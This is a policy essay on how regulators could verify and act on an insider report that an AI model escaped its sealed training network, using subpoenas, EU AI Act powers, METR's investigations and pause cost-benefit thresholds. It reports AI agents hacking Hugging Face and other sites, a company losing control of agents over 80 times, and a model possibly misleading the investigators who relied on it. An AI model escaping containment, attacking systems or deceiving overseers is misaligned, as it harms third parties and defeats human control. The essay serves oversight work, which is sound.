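Inspectors can rerun the original task with the saved model in a sealed network to see whether the model tries to escape, which would help show whether it caused the traffic. They can then test the current model behind the new barriers in the same network. Both tests need specialists, and probably the company's own staff to set up the systems. The model could escape during a careless rerun, so the test network must have no physical connection to the internet.

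There is a good argument for asking the company much sooner, because if a security team had rented the outside machine, a manager might be able to prove it within an hour and save everyone a week's work. But a company that learns of the allegation before its records are safe has time to prepare an explanation that fits whatever survives. It makes sense to send the preservation order first and written questions soon afterward. A rental invoice dated before the event would be strong evidence for the company, but a bare denial would not be, since Microsoft denied testing GPT-4 in India and then confirmed it.

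### What American states can demand

Officials can begin with a letter, which is quick to write, but the company can decline to answer. In August 2026, 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency about the Hugging Face break-ins (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, which had joined the coalition, announced its subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

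California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation later, in September, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta wanted more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

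More than two months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the incident. That is a long time when a model is still in training, but it is weak evidence of how fast California could act. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), so he may have been given information voluntarily before he used a subpoena. He also had unusual leverage, because when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Investigators can ask what that committee knew and decided.

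California's Government Code allows the head of a state department to subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit. If the company refuses, the department must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. So the state could send a short, specific demand on the second day of the engineer's case, but could not be sure of an answer by the fifth day. SB 53 gives the state no separate power to enter and inspect the company.

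### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is obeying the act. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request, or sends incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

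Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model and its source code. This is more useful than a subpoena for documents for checking the claim about the barriers, because it could let specialists test the model. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and the act does not specify how long an evaluation should take.

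Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the Commission may then investigate. An insider cannot issue an alert, but could give the panel the facts for one. The panel's experts might also spot a misread log before the Commission contacts the company. The alert could expose the insider if it repeats details only a few people knew.

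These powers may not cover the engineer's case. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the engineer's model is still in training, so the company could argue that the Commission has no authority over the model. The Commission might answer that it needs the information to judge how the company manages the models it already sells in Europe, but neither side could be confident of winning.

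### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outside evaluators have already done much of what a regulator would need to do, but at the companies' invitation. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, sent two people to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-ins, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They worked on site for six days over three visits, beginning on 29 July 2026, and published their report on 26 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

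Before the investigation, people believed that one or two agents had taken part in the attack. The investigation found that there were about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

A regulator could also use the team's methods. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company ran a simpler, broader search and supplied nearly 1,200, some overlapping with the first set. The investigators then chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An official could likewise test a company's logs by picking events from one set of records and looking for them in another.

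Wijk and colleagues revised the report substantially after each return visit. Until their third visit, they thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project stage, when it was part of an agent's name. An official who issues an order after two days on site should expect some of the supporting facts to change.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in the time available, so the team had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents made errors that people did not notice for some time, and one overlooked a large amount of data. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A state could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, if it could avoid exposing the first company's secrets.

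OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could redact any nonpublic information. Because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the report could not settle whether the two employees who had emailed executives about weak monitoring were right. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

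OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR took no payment for its work but depended on OpenAI for data.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's longer study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a quantity that is harder to check than an event. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer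 to 1.3 or 3 times.

The investigators could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

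METR did not find a plain falsehood in Anthropic's public wording, which was consistent with the company's central estimate, but the wording understated how close the company might be to a threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who made the same allegation could have pointed an official to the private report. Anyone with both documents could have compared them in an afternoon.

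Securities filings can also be checked this way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public report that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

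The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, because faster progress at rival companies could add to the danger, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and thinks members should read the full report.

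METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access might not have ended the argument. The number of redactions is also a bad measure of how good an investigation was. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's earlier review of the company's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but those reviewers had worked from a single company document and had far less to reveal.

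### Interviewing staff before anyone complains

*Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that government officials routinely hold confidential interviews with experts, including employees of the leading developers. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions and can follow up on their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a similar approach on a smaller scale, in which a third party would survey or interview employees, managers and leaders about how much AI speeds up their work.

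Like random inspections, routine interviews would help hide who had complained. Officials would also know beforehand which teams run which systems and how worried the staff usually are, so they could tell when something had changed. But interviews take up researchers' time, give officials secrets they might leak, and produce many opinions that nobody can verify. Employees may also say little if their managers know who attended.

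The same methods appear in plans for checking whether countries obey an agreement to limit AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware in or attached to AI chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. It makes sense to combine them because a country that tampers with a monitoring device would still have to stop its engineers from reporting the violation.

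However, governments can intimidate witnesses more easily than companies can. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council that his team had asked eleven people for private interviews in Baghdad. All of them would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the government's monitoring office. Iraq had no weapons stockpiles, so anyone who took these refusals as a sign of hidden stockpiles would have been wrong. Staff at an AI company may refuse a private interview because they are afraid or because a lawyer told them to, so a refusal is weak evidence against the company.

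### How the engineer's first week might go

Suppose the official interviews the engineer on Monday. On Tuesday the owner of the outside machine, who has never dealt with the company, finds a record of a visit at 2:14 a.m. That afternoon the state sends preservation orders to all the frontier developers in California, and on Wednesday it subpoenas three months of the company's traffic records. The official asks the company about contact with outside machines, and on Thursday it replies that a security team had rented some as practice targets.

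If the company's invoice lists the right address and predates the visit, the official has to go back to the owner, who may have rented out the machine through a reseller without knowing the customer. The complaint might then turn out to be an honest mistake, and checking it would have taken some storage and a few days of staff time. Suppose instead that the invoice lists different machines, and on Friday an inspector finds the 2:14 a.m. visit in the company's own records, along with visits to four other outside machines the engineer never knew about. The escape would then be close to certain, and larger than the engineer had reported.

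This schedule depends on the company's cooperation. If the company contests the subpoena, the inspector might not see the records for a month, and the official would have to rely on the engineer and the owner of one machine. Even if the company cooperates, nobody will have tested the new barriers by Friday evening, and the model will still be training behind them.

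## What emergency action can an insider report justify?

For decades, American inspectors have had the power to close dangerous mines and nuclear plants, and workers often tell them where to look. Under the laws these inspectors use, a worker's report is reason to investigate at once, but an official has to find evidence of the danger before ordering anyone to stop work.

### How mine and nuclear regulators use reports

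Section 103(g) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gives a miners' representative, or any miner at a mine without one, the right to an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an imminent danger exists or that the mine is breaking a safety rule. The person must sign a written complaint, and the mine's operator must receive a copy without any miner's name on it by the time the inspection begins. If the complaint describes an imminent danger, the government must notify the operator immediately, which gives the operator a chance to get people out but means the inspector loses the advantage of surprise.

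The power to stop work comes from section 107(a). An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to remove people from the affected part of the mine and keep them out until the danger is gone. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the operator can correct it. The inspector must describe the condition in detail in the order, and the operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to change or cancel the order.

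A miner's complaint alone is therefore never enough to justify an order to evacuate a mine. The inspector would issue the same order after finding the same danger on a routine visit, and the operator cannot get it canceled by showing that the miner had a grudge.

Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can order a reactor's owner to shut it down immediately. The owner can challenge the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. When the NRC adopted this wording in 1992, it explained that evidence is adequate if it would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. The NRC would need stronger evidence to win at a full hearing, but an unchecked accusation would rarely meet even this standard.

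In March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. It investigated the report before acting, but still ordered the owner to shut down the plant within about a week. The shutdown was very expensive, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

An AI regulator would find it harder to check a report. A mine inspector can measure explosive gas with a handheld meter in a minute, whereas specialists might need weeks to test a model's safeguards. Mine and nuclear inspectors also have a legal right to enter sites, but SB 53 doesn't give California that right over AI developers. The mining law is a better argument for giving the state a right to inspect than for letting it act on a report alone, which a state that cannot inspect may be tempted to do.

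### Comparing the cost of a pause with the harm

Neither the mining law nor the nuclear rule gives a number for how likely a danger must be. A simple calculation can supply one. Suppose a measure costs C, and would avert harm worth H if the claim is true. If the probability that the claim is true is p, the measure averts harm worth p × H on average. It is worth taking when that amount exceeds the cost, or:

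p > C ÷ H

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a training run costs $10 million a day in idle chips, wasted staff time and lost advantage over rivals, and that stopping would avert $1 billion of harm if the claim is true. SB 53 treats an incident as a catastrophe at $1 billion of property damage. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so $1 billion is equivalent to roughly 75 deaths.

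A three-day pause costs $30 million, which is 3% of $1 billion, so the official should order it if the claim is more than 3% likely to be true. A 90-day halt costs $900 million, so the claim would have to be more than 90% likely. The table applies these thresholds to the invented case, using the probabilities of an escape calculated earlier from the engineer's complaint and a possible second report.

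| Evidence | Probability of an escape | Three-day pause (needs 3%) | 90-day halt (needs 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report alone | 38% | Justified | Not justified |
| A second engineer who relied on the same internal message | 55% | Justified | Not justified |
| A second engineer who found the escape independently | 95% | Justified | Justified |

American judges weigh temporary injunctions in a similar way. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should multiply the harm each side would suffer if the ruling went against it by the probability that that side is right, and grant the injunction if the result is larger for the plaintiff.

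Posner's formula counts the developer's losses only if the claim is false. This hardly changes the threshold for a three-day pause, but a 90-day halt would need about a 47% chance that the claim is true instead of 90%, so reports from two engineers who relied on the same message could justify it. Idle chips are a waste whether or not the engineer is right, which favors counting the full cost. The argument for Posner's version is that a company whose model really is escaping has no good claim to keep training it, and should perhaps bear the cost of stopping as part of operating safely.

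### Testing the assumptions

The table overstates the case for acting on the engineer's report because it treats an escape as the $1 billion harm. The reported escape would already have happened, so an order could prevent only later harm. Suppose that after a real escape, there is a 10% chance that further training would lead to the $1 billion loss. Stopping would then avert $100 million on average. The pause would be justified only if the probability of an escape were at least 30%, and the probability given the engineer's report is just above that. The 90-day halt would cost nine times what it averts, so it would be unjustified even if the escape were certain.

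To justify a long halt once they are fairly sure about the escape, officials need evidence about the barriers and about what the model could do if it got through them. More proof of the escape does little to help.

The size of the harm is also uncertain, and the thresholds are very sensitive to it:

| Harm averted if the claim is true | Three-day pause | 90-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | Never justified |
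| $1 billion | 3% | 90% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 9% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.9% |

If the harm could take several values, the official should use their average, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of a $100 billion loss adds as much to that average as a certain loss of $1 billion, but an official who considered only the most likely outcome would ignore it.

Extreme losses can also make the rule absurd. With $100 billion at stake, it justifies a 90-day halt when the probability of an escape is only 0.9%. The official in the invented case thought an escape was 2% likely before the engineer wrote, so on these figures the state should already have halted the run, and every similar run, without any report. That conclusion may be right, but it would support a general law on training AI more than action based on the engineer's report. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough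 to tell 0.5% from 2%, which is also a problem for the rule.

The official should therefore ask for evidence of the harm as well as of the event. That evidence might be a test in which the model broke into the kind of software that controls a power grid, together with proof that the model can reach the internet. With such evidence, ordering a short pause makes sense even if the probability of harm is low, because a mistaken pause is far easier to undo than a catastrophe.

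The 3% threshold also holds only if a three-day pause averts as much harm as a 90-day halt. If the danger is spread evenly over 90 days, a three-day pause averts only a thirtieth of the harm, or about $33 million, and the probability required to justify it rises to 90%, the same as for the halt. A short pause is justified at a much lower probability only if most of the danger falls within those three days or if somebody can use the time to remove it, such as by physically disconnecting the training network from the internet.

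If an official can investigate equally well while the model trains, only the harm that might occur during the investigation should count as a reason to order a pause. In the engineer's case, asking the owner of the outside machine takes a day or two, so it may be better to ask before ordering a pause, unless the engineer says the model is still getting out.

At the end of a three-day pause, the official can use whatever the investigation has found to weigh the burden of another three days against the harm they might prevent. But thirty consecutive pauses would add up to a 90-day halt that nobody had justified as a whole. The law could prevent this by requiring new evidence for each extension.

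False alarms add costs that the simple rule leaves out. If an official pauses 100 training runs on reports that are each 38% likely to be true, about 62 of the pauses will be mistaken. Suppose each mistaken pause does another $100 million of damage because judges and the public take the next warning less seriously. The three-day pause is then justified only if the report is at least about 12% likely to be true. At 12%, the pause averts $120 million of harm on average. It costs $30 million plus an 88% chance of the further $100 million, or $118 million on average.

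Pausing on weak evidence would also make reports less reliable. If a single complaint were enough to stop a training run, more people would invent complaints, and the probability assigned to a report like the engineer's would have to fall below 38%.

### Who can order a developer to stop?

California's SB 53 contains no clear power to halt training or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties after a breach, but penalties do not stop a training run under way. To stop one, the state has to ask a judge to apply more general laws, such as those against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

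A California judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the company. The state must show, in a sworn statement, that great or irreparable injury would occur before the judge could hear both sides. The judge must then hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason for the delay. This is probably the fastest way for the state to stop the engineer's company. If the engineer gives the sworn statement, however, the company will probably learn who complained. The owner of the outside machine could give one without that risk.

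Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". As under the mining law, a tip would not be enough for this, because the concern has to come from an official evaluation.

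The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterward. Article 93 is better suited to models on sale than to a model in training, which the AI Act may not cover.

The federal government might get a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Reuters learned about from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the negotiations, but in mid-September 2026 they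 had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The engineer fears what the model will do during training, so a power to block releases would come too late. The draft would also override state AI laws. Without a text, it is impossible to judge whether it would displace the general laws that states now use against AI developers. If it did, the federal government could block a release, but nobody could stop a dangerous training run. Congress has also been slow to act. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September.

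### Florida's request for an injunction

States have already asked OpenAI to stop some of its work, first by letter and then through the courts. In August 2026, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-ins (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and immediately stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

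The attorneys general relied mostly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, but they also quoted insiders from press reports. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices had told Reuters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several fast tests running at once. Their account helped explain how OpenAI could have missed the attack, but it wasn't needed to establish that the attack had happened. The request was also narrow, since it covered only the kind of test that had gone wrong and left OpenAI free to train and sell other models. It was made by letter, and OpenAI could lawfully refuse it.

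Florida went much further. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they had misled people about the safety of ChatGPT. In a statement about the suit, he accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

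On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wanted the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The evidence about OpenAI's agents included the Hugging Face break-ins, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health statistics site.

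Florida also cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by AI models. In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, Walker and Lotz (2026) note that the incidents varied in severity and that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of incidents is therefore better evidence of the companies' trouble controlling their models than of an imminent catastrophe.

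Uthmeier's lawyers argued that OpenAI had asked the government "to tie them to the mast", because Altman had publicly supported slowing AI development. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can want a slowdown that binds all its rivals without wanting a court to stop it alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

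Some of the best insider evidence came out too late for Florida to use. The New York Times published its account of the OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring on 29 September, the day after Uthmeier filed the motion. Those emails would have supported an order about how OpenAI tests its models, but would have been much weaker support for stopping all new models, including ones that OpenAI might have tested safely.

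OpenAI had also stopped training its most capable models a few days before Florida filed the motion, which might reasonably have led a judge to ask what an injunction would add. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could end it at any time, and it did so on 1 October. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have granted Florida's request.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation that began in September. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in an insecure environment without enough oversight, and of misleading the public about it. It alleges that this broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the whole community shares.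 Neither claim relies on SB 53, so neither is affected by another state agency's finding that the Hugging Face attack was too minor to report under that law.

The most important evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An admission like this is strong evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. But it doesn't show how serious each incident was, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all of them.

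Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He uses this forecast to show why the case is urgent and relies on other evidence for what OpenAI's agents did. This is sensible, because if a judge rejected the forecast entirely, the state could still try to prove that OpenAI had tested its models carelessly and misled people.

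Most of the complaint is still only an accusation. Bonta makes the allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but does not have to prove them at this stage. OpenAI objects that he seems to be targeting it alone for a problem all the leading AI companies have recognized (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also says it has engaged constructively with his office.

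Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, and he wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than a one-hour pause would cost at $10 million a day. It could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

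Bonta's lawsuit was not an emergency action. He sued four months after the break-ins, and the remedies Xinhua lists do not include a temporary order. His experience with subpoenas also suggests that an official with an urgent complaint is unlikely to get quick answers. He served one on 30 September, and according to the complaint, OpenAI had so far supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court is known to have ordered OpenAI to change anything.

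Private groups can also ask a court for an order. In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They rely on news reports of incidents such as a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Suing several developers answers the objection that OpenAI is being singled out, but the nonprofits will need evidence against each one, because an escape at one company does not prove that another has weak barriers.

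### Developers' objections and possible safeguards

Developers can fairly object to losing money before they have a chance to answer. The US Constitution forbids a state from taking property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. But the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors stop surface mining immediately when they found a danger to the public. The law limited what inspectors could treat as an emergency and gave mine operators a quick way to challenge the inspectors' orders.

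A short order still needs prompt review. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because an expert's test gave them good reason to think he was at fault. But it ruled for the trainer because state law did not guarantee him a hearing before he served the whole suspension.

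A three-day pause would be over before most courts could hear the company, so a state could stop a developer repeatedly without ever defending its evidence. A judge or an independent review officer would have to be available on the first day. The state should also hold a fuller hearing later, even if the pause has ended, so that a mistaken order leads to a ruling against the official who issued it.

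Developers may also object that they cannot answer an accusation they are not allowed to see. Giving them the full complaint could reveal who the engineer is, even with the name removed. The official can avoid much of this problem by relying on evidence gathered after the complaint, as the agency that inspected Theranos did. The company can then see and challenge the outside machine's record without learning who told the state to look for it.

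Cost is a stronger objection to long halts than to short ones. A company might be unable to recover $900 million lost over 90 days. A private party that wins a temporary injunction in California usually has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction proves mistaken, but public bodies are exempt. The state could promise to repay a company's direct costs, such as idle chips, if a reviewer finds that the state acted without adequate evidence. This would discourage careless orders, but at $10 million a day it might also frighten officials out of issuing justified ones, so the legislature would probably have to set the money aside in advance.

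A halt also gives the developer's rivals time to catch up, and they may be no more careful. A three-day halt would make little difference to the race between them, but a 90-day halt might. Lawmakers could make this fairer by applying the same rules to every frontier developer. The competitive harm would not justify leaving a model running when there is good evidence that it is about to escape, just as competition does not justify keeping a dangerous mine open.

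Written reasons would make an emergency order easier to review. In the engineer's case, a three-day order could identify the model and prohibit the company from training it or using it internally, while allowing staff to preserve it and test the barriers. The order could also describe the outside machine's record of the 2:14 a.m. visit and explain why another escape might happen within days, so the company would know what it had to disprove. California adopted a system for certifying independent AI evaluators in September 2026, so a certified team might eventually be able to test the barriers for the state.

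The order should expire after three days unless the state produces new evidence. If the company shows on the first morning that it had rented the outside machine for an authorized test, the official should let training resume that day.
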